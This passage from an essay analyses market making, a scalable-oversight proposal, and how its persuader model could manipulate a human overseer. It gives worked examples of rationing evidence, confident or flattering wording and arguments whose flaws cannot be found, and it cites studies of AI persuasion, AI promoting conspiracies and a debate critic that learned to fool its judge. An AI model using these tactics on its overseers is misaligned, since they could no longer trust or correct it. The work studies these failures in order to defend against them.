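If the reward equals the distance the buyer's estimate moves, the expert gains from splitting up his evidence only when the estimate changes direction. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.7 earns 0.1 twice, the same 0.2 as moving it there directly. But suppose the question is whether a drug works, and the expert has three trials to show: a large favorable one, an unfavorable one and a smaller favorable one. Shown together, they would move the buyer's estimate from 0.5 to 0.7. If he releases them one at a time in that order, her estimate rises to 0.9, falls to 0.3 and then rises to 0.7. He earns 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.4, seven times as much, although her final estimate is the same.

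He can do this many more times with smaller pieces of evidence. Suppose he has ten facts that each double the odds of "yes" and eight that each halve them. If he shows the buyer all eighteen at once, she moves from 0.5 to 0.8 and he earns 0.3. If he shows her the ten favorable facts and then the eight unfavorable ones, she moves to 0.999 and back to 0.8, and he earns about 0.7. If he alternates them one by one, she moves back and forth between 0.5 and 0.67 for sixteen steps before the last two facts bring her to 0.8, and he earns almost 3. Evidence moves people furthest when they are undecided, so he earns more by keeping her undecided.

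The problem also arises outside Grace's scheme. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite a 2005 result by Johannes Hörner and Andrzej Skrzypacz showing that someone selling information can earn more by revealing it gradually, through a sequence of partly informative signals.

Market making is partly protected against this because Adv is rewarded for moving M's forecast of the *final* verdict, whereas Grace's expert is rewarded for moving the buyer's current opinion. If M has learned that an unfavorable trial usually follows a favorable one, its forecast shouldn't jump to 0.9. A patient Adv would then have to find reversals that M's forecast doesn't account for.

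Hubinger's main protection is to make Adv myopic. We can see what this achieves with the three drug trials, if we assume that they are independent, that M's price follows the overseer's belief, and that Adv can put any of them in one message. The large favorable trial raised the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, the unfavorable one divided them by 21, and the small favorable one multiplied them by about 5.4. A myopic Adv has these choices for its first message, among others:

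| First message | Belief moves from 0.50 to | Reward for this step |
|---|---|---|
| All three trials | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| The large favorable trial | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| The unfavorable trial | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Both favorable trials | 0.98 | 0.48 |

Because it is myopic, it shows both favorable trials at once instead of rationing them. It leaves out the unfavorable one, which would reduce its reward by 0.28. Its first step therefore overshoots the truth by more than the patient expert's did. The overseer started 0.20 away from what the evidence supports and is now 0.28 away, on the other side.

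If there is another round, Adv will bring up the unfavorable trial itself, because doing so now earns it the missing 0.28. The overseer then finishes at 0.70, and Adv's total is 0.76, a little over half of what the patient expert earned. But if there is no other round, or if the overseer can't follow the statistics in the unfavorable trial, her verdict stays at or near 0.98.

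## Rhetoric and the use of human bias

Even after showing the overseer every relevant fact about the software update, Adv still has to choose its words. It can write that the filter "may miss" some dangerous characters or "completely fails" to stop them, and it can make the point once or five times. These choices add no evidence, so they wouldn't change an ideal reader's verdict. But if they change this overseer's verdict, and M has learned that they do, Adv is rewarded for the resulting change in M's prediction.

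Style sometimes carries information. When a careful colleague says "definitely", you learn that she has checked. But the word is no longer evidence of checking once the writer picks it for its effect on you. Similarly, a longer argument may contain more reasons or only more sentences.

### How training finds what works

This can happen without Adv aiming to deceive. Suppose M's price is 0.50 and Adv tries two wordings of the same fact. The cautious wording would move the price to 0.62 and the confident one to 0.66, for rewards of 0.12 and 0.16. Training then makes confident wording a little more likely next time, whether or not the fact justifies it. After thousands of questions, Adv will have picked up whatever habits move this overseer. Some will be good, such as putting the main point first, but training reinforces the habit of sounding sure in the same way.

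Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, came close to building such a system. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model instructed to change their minds, and rated it again. For part of the study, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn, the chat model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. The predictor plays much the same role as M, and choosing the top-scoring draft resembles how Adv tries out arguments on M.

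With Meta's openly available Llama models, choosing replies this way moved opinions by a further 2.3 points. A small Llama model went from about 6 points to about 9, at least level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points, although nobody had asked for falsehoods. (With commercial models the gain in persuasion was only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter much.)

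That loss of accuracy is small, but it came from picking among a dozen drafts by models that hadn't learned to write for the predictor, whereas market making would train the writer.

### Volume, confidence and flattery

The same experiments compared eight persuasion strategies. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and an instruction to focus on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Reframing the issue in moral terms was less persuasive than the plain instruction. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

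Many of the claims were false, which makes this result less encouraging for a scheme that relies on evidence. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the set-ups that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be the most persuasive, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

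The number of claims seems to have persuaded people, rather than the falsehoods among them. Telling one model to make information up lowered its accuracy without making it more persuasive. A model pushed to make more claims than it has good evidence for seems to fill the gap with bad ones.

Language models also have the advantage of writing more than people, and faster. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. One group was 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It replied almost instantly and wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. After the debaters had trained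 against the AI, its lead was 4.1 points. The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words per reply and delayed each reply by the time a person would take to write it.

In *Just the Facts* (2026), by contrast, an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and telling it to be brief cut its output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588 without detectably weakening the effect. The two results may be compatible. The slowed-down AI wrote only around 330 words per conversation, so perhaps the first few hundred words produce most of the persuasive effect.

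In that experiment, the only change that clearly weakened the AI was an instruction to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. So rhetoric alone seems fairly ineffective, and Adv would probably get more reward from material that looks like evidence. But readers who can't check a claim can judge it only by how it looks.

A confident tone may help a claim look right. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people. Some were paid for right answers on a ten-question quiz while a chat partner, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding, argued for one of the two options. Quiz takers chose the option Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", and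 in the researchers' statistical model these accounted for a little under a fifth of its advantage. This analysis was exploratory, and the words may stand in for something else about Claude's style. A second model, DeepSeek v3, used even more of them but was less persuasive.

There is similar evidence about flattery. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered tricky questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser, usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, was instructed to argue for a particular answer. When it flattered the person, the odds of persuading them were about 1.5 times as high, after adjusting for their initial confidence and whether the answer was true. Misleading statements had about the same association with persuasion, while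 appeals to authority were associated with failure to persuade. Flattery in the adviser's first message also predicted persuasion, which makes it less likely that the association arose only because people who were already being persuaded attracted more compliments.

### Whether falsehood persuades as well as truth

These methods would matter little if they worked only for true conclusions. Most of the political statements had no agreed right answer, so they can't show whether the methods also work for false conclusions, but two of the quiz experiments and a set of experiments on conspiracy theories can.

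In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after a model argued for or against it. An automated fact-check of the theories in the first three studies classed 91% as false, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

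| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Toward truth | Toward falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Change in quiz accuracy, compared with no partner | +12.2 points | −15.1 points |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek v3 | The same | +8.3 | −17.5 |
| Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o without safeguards | Movement of belief in the direction argued | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Costello and colleagues, standard GPT-4o | The same | 12.9 | 11.9 |
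| Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | The same | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Jones and colleagues, people 50% confident | Estimated share who switched to the adviser's answer | 83% | 82% |
| Jones and colleagues, people 90% confident | The same | 77% | 60% |

Claude was more persuasive in its quiz experiment when it argued for the right answer, although the quiz figures make its false arguments look stronger than they were. People without a partner got 70.2% of the answers right, so scores could rise by only 29.8 percentage points but fall by 70.2. Claude produced about 41% of the possible gain and 22% of the possible loss. Quiz takers also followed it 89% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 46% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, though that was still enough to lower their scores badly.

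In the conspiracy experiments, arguments for and against a theory had almost equal average effects until the researchers restricted the model to accurate arguments. However, with the safeguards removed, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

People couldn't tell from the quality of the conversation that they were being misled. They rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against them, and as containing more that was new to them. This is a problem for any check that relies on asking the overseer whether an argument was good.

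The accuracy instruction cut the misleading effect by about two thirds and left the truthful effect roughly unchanged. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model began assembling accurate facts and ended up arguing against the conspiracy. When it kept arguing for the theory, it could still mislead people by giving them suggestive facts without context.

Newer models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracies by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 was instructed to raise belief but mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently train a model to behave this way. In market making, though, Adv's reward would work against that training whenever a false argument moves the price further than a true one.

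Jones and colleagues found that people who were right and 90% sure of it were much harder to mislead than people who were right but only 50% sure. For the less confident group, it made almost no difference whether the adviser argued for the truth. Already being confident in the right answer may be the most important condition for truth to have an advantage. An overseer who needs help with a question usually lacks that confidence. The programmer who hasn't read the code, for example, knows little that would contradict a false claim.

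The overseer might learn from experience which adviser to distrust, but that seems to require feedback. In one experiment, an adviser argued for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row, and the researchers told participants the right answer after each one. In the fifth conversation, that adviser persuaded 61% of people, while an adviser that had been right four times persuaded 95%. In a second experiment without feedback, the figures were 89% and 90%. When the researchers repeated the comparison on questions people had answered correctly and with great confidence, the always-wrong adviser still persuaded 48% of those who got no feedback.

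People can sometimes supply the feedback themselves. In the quiz experiment, people followed Claude's advice less often (60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%) after they stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while it argued for the wrong one. This works only where the overseer knows enough to catch the mistake. On the questions market making is meant for, nobody can tell her afterward which arguments were false.

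### Confirmation bias and the habit of deferring

People's beliefs about AI are another source of error. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to signs that it isn't. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. A person who expects the system to be right is prone to both.

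Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied bias in people who had to judge a model's answers to questions they knew little about. They began by reexamining an encouraging 2022 result from Samuel Bowman and colleagues, who reported that people who talked with a language model did better on hard questions than either the people or the model alone. One explanation was that participants had cross-examined the model and caught its mistakes.

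In the transcripts, people who ended up with the right answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who ended up with the wrong one (5.6). People did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The pattern didn't appear on the other test, which asked about long stories that nobody had time to finish reading.

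Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered what they knew and copied the model on the rest. Some invented numbers show how well this can work. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, so she scores 55% alone, while the model scores 70% on questions of every kind. If she answers what she knows and copies the model otherwise, she scores 82%, without having caught a single error on any question where she needed help. Once the model knows everything she knows, she adds nothing. (People presumably also talk longer about harder questions, so the transcripts don't prove that this is what happened.)

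The team then ran a pilot with 192 people recruited online, who each answered four two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone got 75% right. People who chatted with it freely got 69%, which was significantly worse. People who also saw the model's arguments for both answers got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

The main study used 106 freelancers in the UK, who had more time and better tools. Over several weeks, they each worked through 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a probability for each option, read an answer written by GPT-4, and gave their probabilities again. Then they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave final probabilities. They were warned that GPT-4's answers were right most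 of the time but not always. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them test its answer. These didn't help. Participants with the research questions got 73% right and those without got 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Again, neither group beat GPT-4's own 75%. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with the research questions did significantly worse on all three of the study's main measures, but the 39 people in the second wave showed no such difference.

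On average, online research raised people's confidence in GPT-4's answers even when the answers were wrong. Confidence rose more when the answers were right, so the research still had some value. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer explained that she had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI."

Her reasoning isn't foolish, because finding no objection is some evidence that an answer is right, but that evidence may deserve little weight. Suppose she starts out 75% confident, and her search would turn up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and for no right ones. If she finds nothing, her confidence should rise to 81%. If she finds a contradiction, it should drop to zero. Over many wrong answers, her average confidence should therefore fall to about 57%. The freelancers' average confidence rose on wrong answers, which suggests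 that they gave too much weight to finding nothing, or counted any material that agreed with GPT-4 as confirmation. The set had only 12 wrong answers, so some of the rise may also be bad luck in what was available on the web.

The research questions may have made the search worse. Specialists reviewed the questions GPT-4 had written for its own wrong answers and judged only 39% of them likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer. Even among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

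GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were already old models when the paper appeared, and the procedures were much simpler than market making. Nobody in the main study argued against GPT-4's answer, and the paper notes that stronger procedures or expert judges might do better. Newer models are right more often, so copying their answers works better on average, but judges are less likely to suspect the errors that remain.

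Confirmation bias both hinders and helps Adv. An overseer who firmly believes the update is safe will resist even a sound argument that it isn't, so Adv gets less reward for showing it to her. But Adv can also use her existing beliefs as premises. The invented rule that large updates nearly always open holes will persuade a programmer who already half believes it, and she is unlikely to spend 20 minutes looking for counterexamples.

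### Errors that a panel would share

Asking several overseers instead of one reduces errors only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose five people each judge a question, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only 16% of the time, but if the same arguments fool all five together, the majority will be wrong 30% of the time, as often as one person would be.

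Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that some questions reliably produce shared errors. Their paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, is about using AI agents to research the safety of future AI systems. They use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for tasks that have no clear criteria for a good answer and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to supervise. For example, people are very good at recognizing a picture of a bus, even though it is difficult to specify what makes it one.

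Judging how much a body of research proves is a harder case. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, although they lacked evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A vote among physicists in 1880 would have given the wrong answer, however many of them took part. Physicists corrected the mistake because later experiments kept exposing it, but a market that settles on the overseer's verdict pays out before any such correction arrives.

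People also find it hard to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another. Suppose ten papers would each, taken alone, double the odds that a new AI system is safe. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1,024, but if all ten rest entirely on one shared assumption, they only multiply the odds by 2. An overseer who overlooks the assumption will be far too confident that the system is safe, even if each paper is correct taken alone. Adv could therefore profit by presenting one reason as ten, without saying anything false.

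Bowkis and colleagues add that training on human approval makes the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose a model starts with 100 flawed arguments, 80 with flaws that people usually notice and 20 with flaws that they usually miss. If reviewers catch 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, 8 and 18 remain. The total drops from 100 to 26, but the share with hard-to-notice flaws rises from a fifth to more than two thirds. They argue for this effect but don't measure it. The same pressure would apply to Adv, since an argument that the overseer sees through won't move her verdict.

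### One judge over many rounds

No experiment described here trained a persuader against a single judge over many rounds, as market making would. Most of the models followed an instruction to persuade. The reply-picking system in the political experiments did learn from people's reactions, but through brief contact with thousands of different people. Tailoring messages to individuals added only 0.4 points on average in those experiments. That is weak reassurance, because the models were given only a person's starting opinion, her reasons for it and some facts such as her age and politics. Adv would benefit, through M, from a long record of one overseer's verdicts.

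The overseer might also do better than the people in these studies. She could be an expert with hours to spend, whereas conversations in the first adviser experiment averaged 1.2 minutes. She might come to recognize Adv's habits, as the quiz takers seem to have begun to do with Claude, or she might get used to them.

How long an effect lasts also matters less to Adv than to a political campaign. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people in the political experiments retained only 36% to 42% of the change in their opinions. A market that settles as soon as the overseer finishes reading would pay Adv for the full initial change in the overseer's opinion.

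The persuaders in these studies also had a fixed side to argue for, whereas Adv can earn rewards by rebutting itself.

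## Whether rebuttal makes manipulation unprofitable

Adv's remark about the 400 passed tests moved the overseer from 0.50 to 0.20. An easy reply is that none of the tests touched the changed file, and once she reads it, she returns to 0.50. The main defense of market making is that Adv itself will supply replies like this one, so misleading her will no longer benefit it.

The remark lowers M's price to 0.20, but the overseer would be at 0.50 if she read the reply, so Adv can earn 0.30 in the next round by writing it. Over many questions, M learns that a reply usually follows a boast about tests and that the verdict ends up near 0.50. M then stops lowering its price in response to the boast, and Adv earns nothing by boasting. In the comments on *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger says that, in the limit, Adv should stop favoring an argument that convinces the overseer only temporarily,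 provided some other argument would change her mind back.

But M's foresight also removes the reward for the reply. Suppose M keeps its price at 0.50 after the boast because it expects a reply, and only one round remains. Replying would leave the price at 0.50 and earn Adv nothing. Writing something irrelevant would leave the overseer at 0.20, so M's price would drop to 0.20 and Adv would earn 0.30. Adv therefore wouldn't reply, and 0.50 would be the wrong price. A price of 0.20 would also be wrong, because the reply would then earn 0.30 and Adv would write it. If these are Adv's only options, they earn the same at a price of 0.35, with Adv replying half the time. The boast still moves the price by 0.15, and the overseer ends up misled half the time.

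In this example, rebuttal halves the profit from a misleading remark but doesn't eliminate that profit. The result depends on Adv knowing which round is last, which would be harder to predict if the loop ran until the price settled.

### Questioning earlier copies of Adv

Hubinger adds a tool from research on debate. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on debates between people, Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters would say something vague early on and later pick whichever meaning suited them. Their solution was to save a copy of the debater at each statement. The opponent can question the copy later, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since been disputed. A dishonest debater therefore has to commit to the details in advance or risk a contradiction that the opponent can show to the judge.

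In market making, each argument would come with a frozen copy of Adv from when it wrote that argument. In a later round, Adv could question the copy or inspect its internal workings, then show the overseer that the copy had known its claim was false. M should learn that lies get caught and stop moving its price in response to them. Hubinger claims this only for lies that will be caught, though he hopes that includes all of them.

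Cross-examination might help with the boast about the tests, even though the boast isn't a lie. Adv could query the copy about whether any test ran the changed file and show the overseer the answer. But the later Adv is nearly the same model as the copy, so it probably had this information already. Cross-examination mostly gives Adv better evidence to show the overseer, and Adv must still gain some reward by showing it. As Hubinger points out, cross-examination also doesn't keep M honest.

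### What a reply has to achieve

Adv may have no good reply to a misleading argument. Refuting the invented rule that large updates nearly always open holes requires a count of how many do. If nobody has made that count, Adv can only answer that the rule has no support, which may undo only part of the argument's effect.

Other replies exist but are too long. If the overseer in Rohin Shah's example of the 100 numbers can add only two at a time, fully refuting Adv's misleading sample takes 99 additions. Two debaters could settle it in about seven steps. One states a total for each half of the list, the other disputes one of the totals, and they keep halving until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. Shah argues that market making can't use this shortcut because the overseer has no reason to believe what Adv says about half the list.

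Hubinger's answer is to let Adv quote M. If M gives the right total for each half, the overseer only has to add the two totals. He suggests the same approach for bad arguments in general. Adv could reply that M predicts "no" when asked whether the argument should convince the overseer. This reply would fit in any transcript, but the overseer would have to trust M on questions she can't check. Shah worries that this could spoil the training, since Adv could quote M's mistakes while M is still learning, and the overseer would treat them as correct. He also doubts that most questions break down into simpler ones as neatly as a sum does.

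The overseer also has to understand the rebuttal. Hubinger concedes that a false argument might still convince her after she has heard every counterargument. In that case, a rebuttal would not change her mind, so there would be no reward for making it.

The overseer also has to read the rebuttal. A commenter called Ofer asked Hubinger to imagine that Adv's first argument moves her as far as possible from M's opening price and persuades her not to look at anything that follows. The price would then stay where that argument put it, and Adv would collect the largest possible reward. The market would appear to have settled, since no further argument could move it. Another commenter gave the example of a message telling her to run out of the room. Ofer added that debate seems to have the same problem.

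The developers could require the overseer to read the whole transcript, but they can't make her give it any weight. Adv could truthfully write in its first message that a system rewarded for changing her mind produced everything that follows. If that makes her discount the replies more than the first message, the first message keeps its effect.

### Who gets the last word

Nobody replies to the final argument, so rebuttal protects the overseer least from that one. Instructions for judges can make this worse. Judges of school debates often accept any claim, including a refutation, that nobody has refuted. This gives debaters a reason to answer each other, but it also means that whoever speaks last wins the point.

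In market making, the overseer only has to give her honest opinion after reading everything, so she needn't accept a claim just because nobody answered it. But asking for her honest opinion is a poor way to punish lying. Suppose Adv falsely claims that a famous security firm reviewed the update, and the overseer gives the claim little weight. Exposing the lie would barely change her verdict, so Adv would get almost no reward for doing so. Adv could leave the lie in the transcript, and M could ignore it without penalty.

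Barnes and Christiano make debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the argument goes next, and the debate ends when neither will do so. They introduced this penalty to stop dishonest debaters from repeating the same arguments forever, but it also penalizes prolonging a debate just to have the final say. In Hubinger's scheme, Adv faces no penalty for making another argument.

### Paying for what each contribution turns out to be worth

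Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a payment rule that doesn't depend on the price reflecting the reply in advance. They call it the marginal value mechanism and say it generalizes market making to decisions other than yes-or-no forecasts. Copies of one model, all with the same knowledge, contribute in turn. After each contribution, the evaluator notes what she would decide if she had to stop there. When the copies stop contributing, she uses everything she has learned to estimate how much each contribution improved her decision. Each copy earns that amount, minus the cost of producing its information.

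For a probability forecast with a logarithmic score, a contribution that moved her from *a* to *b* earns

*f* ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *f*) ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*))

where *f* is her belief at the end. The used-car buyer would pay as follows for hearing about the oil leak and the new seal:

| Contribution | Belief | Payment by distance moved | Payment by value judged at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leak | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.047 |
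| The new seal, mentioned afterward | 0.40 to 0.20 | 0.20 | +0.092 |
| Both at once | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.044 |

An inspector who mentions only the leak now loses money when someone else mentions the seal, which someone will do because it earns 0.092. Mentioning the seal earns that much even if everyone expected it, whereas Adv's reward for a reply disappears once M expects it. Apart from rounding, the payments for revealing the leak and the seal separately also add up to the payment for revealing both at once. The total is the same for any number of steps that end at the same belief, so an expert can't earn more by swinging the buyer's belief back and forth.

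All this depends on the correction arriving. If nobody mentions the seal, the buyer's final belief is 0.40, and the leak earns 0.311 when scored against that belief. The number of contributors therefore can't be fixed in advance. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh warn that a fixed group could collude to raise its total reward, and they rely on the chance that another copy will arrive and expose the collusion.

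They also say that if every copy plays its best strategy, only the first one sends a message. It chooses among messages that no later copy could profitably answer, given that the answer could itself be answered, and so on. Of these, it picks the one the evaluator values most on seeing it. In the car example, reporting the leak alone fails this condition because a later copy would profit from mentioning the seal, so the first copy reports both. The evaluator never reads a rebuttal, because the threat of one deters the first copy from sending the misleading message.

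The theorem assumes that she updates by Bayes' rule, so it doesn't cover the effects of tone, length or flattery. And a message that nobody can profitably answer isn't always the most useful one. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a counterexample with abstract claims, which we can illustrate with a hospital choosing between an old drug and a new one. At first the old drug looks better, by one unit of value. The choice then depends on which of these claims the hospital has heard:

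- A trial shows that the new drug works better.
- The patients who got the new drug in that trial were younger, which seems to explain the result.
- A full reanalysis shows that the new drug is better even after allowing for age.

The new drug is better, but mentioning the trial invites the easy objection about age, which makes the trial look like a mistake that lost the hospital one unit. The reanalysis would recover that unit, but it takes 100 units to produce. So no copy mentions the trial, and the hospital stays with the worse drug.

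In this example, the low-cost rebuttal causes the damage. It is true but misleading, and answering it costs too much. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the loss cannot exceed the cost of defending the truth. That guarantee would offer little protection here, because the defense costs a hundred times as much as the decision is worth. In market making, a defense would also use up room in the transcript and the overseer's patience, both of which are scarce on hard questions.

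### When people hear both sides

We can't determine from theory alone how much a reply helps a human reader. The closest evidence comes from debate experiments, which compare people who read two opposed sides with people who hear from a single adviser. In the single-adviser setup, called consultancy, the adviser usually has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early experiments, in which the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges were more accurate with two debaters than with one adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the errors with human advisers in Michael's experiment arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Khan's team found that stronger advisers made judges less accurate, as Recchia and colleagues report,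 whereas more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. This suggests that persuasive skill helps judges find the truth when both sides have it, which is encouraging for rebuttal.

Two later studies also recorded what people believed before they heard any arguments. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half skeptics, to judge factual claims about COVID-19. The debaters and advisers were copies of GPT-4o, and the judges could question them over three rounds. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology, and each person judged only one question.

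| Study | Accuracy before and after two opposed sides | Accuracy before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman, Issaka and colleagues | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% to 57.6% | 51.3% to 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, hearing a debate instead of a single adviser mainly protected people who were already right. Among people who began with the correct answer and were less than 40% confident in it, 41% abandoned it after hearing one adviser, compared with 12% after a debate. Among those who were at least 70% confident, the figures were 27% and 13%. People who began with the wrong answer corrected themselves about as often either way. The rebuttal defense needs this kind of protection, but the protection was partial, since some people still abandoned correct answers after a debate.

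Carro and colleagues' debate group happened to start below chance, so it had more room to improve than the group with one adviser. Its final score of 57.6% is not far above chance. Taking a vote among several judges helped, and with votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate added nothing. Among all the people who had read a debate on the question they were judging, those who were at least 85% confident afterward were right 75% of the time, so they were still overconfident.

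The comparison with a single adviser may make debate look better than it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats forcing the adviser to defend false answers as a weakness of the usual baseline. More importantly, these experiments guarantee a reply, whereas in market making the overseer sees one only if writing it is Adv's most profitable move at that point.

### Tricks that survive a rebuttal stage

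An opponent's rebuttals don't cancel out the effect of style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. Two language models set out the facts, argued for different suspects and then rebutted each other. In most versions, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add logical fallacies, needless jargon or extra length, or to exploit anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one hears first. They rewrote the speeches accusing the real culprit as often as those accusing an innocent suspect.

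The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to tell which of the four tricks worked. About 30% of readers identified which side had been manipulative, and they sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Perhaps a reply that pointed out the trick would have helped the readers who missed it.

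The experiment didn't test a rebuttal aimed at the manipulation itself. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent was still answering the plain version. Adv could attack the trick directly. The researchers also kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, which probably makes the effect larger than it would be for tricks picked at random. The result shows that a rebuttal stage isn't enough on its own, but a rebuttal aimed at the manipulation might do better.

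Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of that gap may come from two of the stories being harder. Carro and colleagues had both debaters speak at once because their earlier work suggested judges favor whoever speaks second. If either position can have the advantage, developers can't correct for it with a simple rule about who speaks last.

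All the debaters in these studies followed instructions, and none had learned from experience what wins. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained both sides in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, although with an AI judge. One model solved math problems while a weaker, fixed model judged the answers. With no critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward went up while its accuracy went down. Adding a critic that earned whatever the solver lost kept the judge reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

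But the critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct, because the judge favored long answers. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to at most 150 words, and they think debate training without some kind of limit probably leads to fooling the judge by default. The limits also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Designers of a market-making scheme would face the same tradeoff, because a limit short enough to leave less room for false rebuttals would also block some true ones.

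These results mostly concern whether judges reach the right answer, not whether an AI gains by lying. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) measured the second question more directly. It found that debate strengthens the incentive to tell the truth as the judge becomes more capable, while a single adviser's incentives don't improve. This is a problem for market making, which is meant for overseers much less capable than the system they judge.

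### Flaws that nobody can find

An honest debater sometimes cannot refute a false argument, even with every reason to do so. Barnes and Christiano found this in debates about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often make an argument so long that neither side could locate its fatal error, though both knew it had one.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number over 600 digits long that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A quick mathematical test shows that it has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that no prime factor is below some number *X* and none is above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these statements is false, but would have to find a factor to say which. A judge could probably see through this case, because the test is much easier than finding the factors. The physics arguments were harder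 to tell apart from honest ones.

A debater can write them by picking a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong, then defending that claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough plausible false claims to support almost anything. The debater doesn't need to know which claims are false.

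Suppose the finished argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and the overseer has time to check 20, which gives her a 2% chance of finding the error. The opponent can tell her there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument of the same length. She will reject good arguments if she always believes the complaint and accept bad ones if she never does. In market making, Adv could therefore move the price with such an argument and have no way of moving it back. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short or robust enough to avoid this problem.

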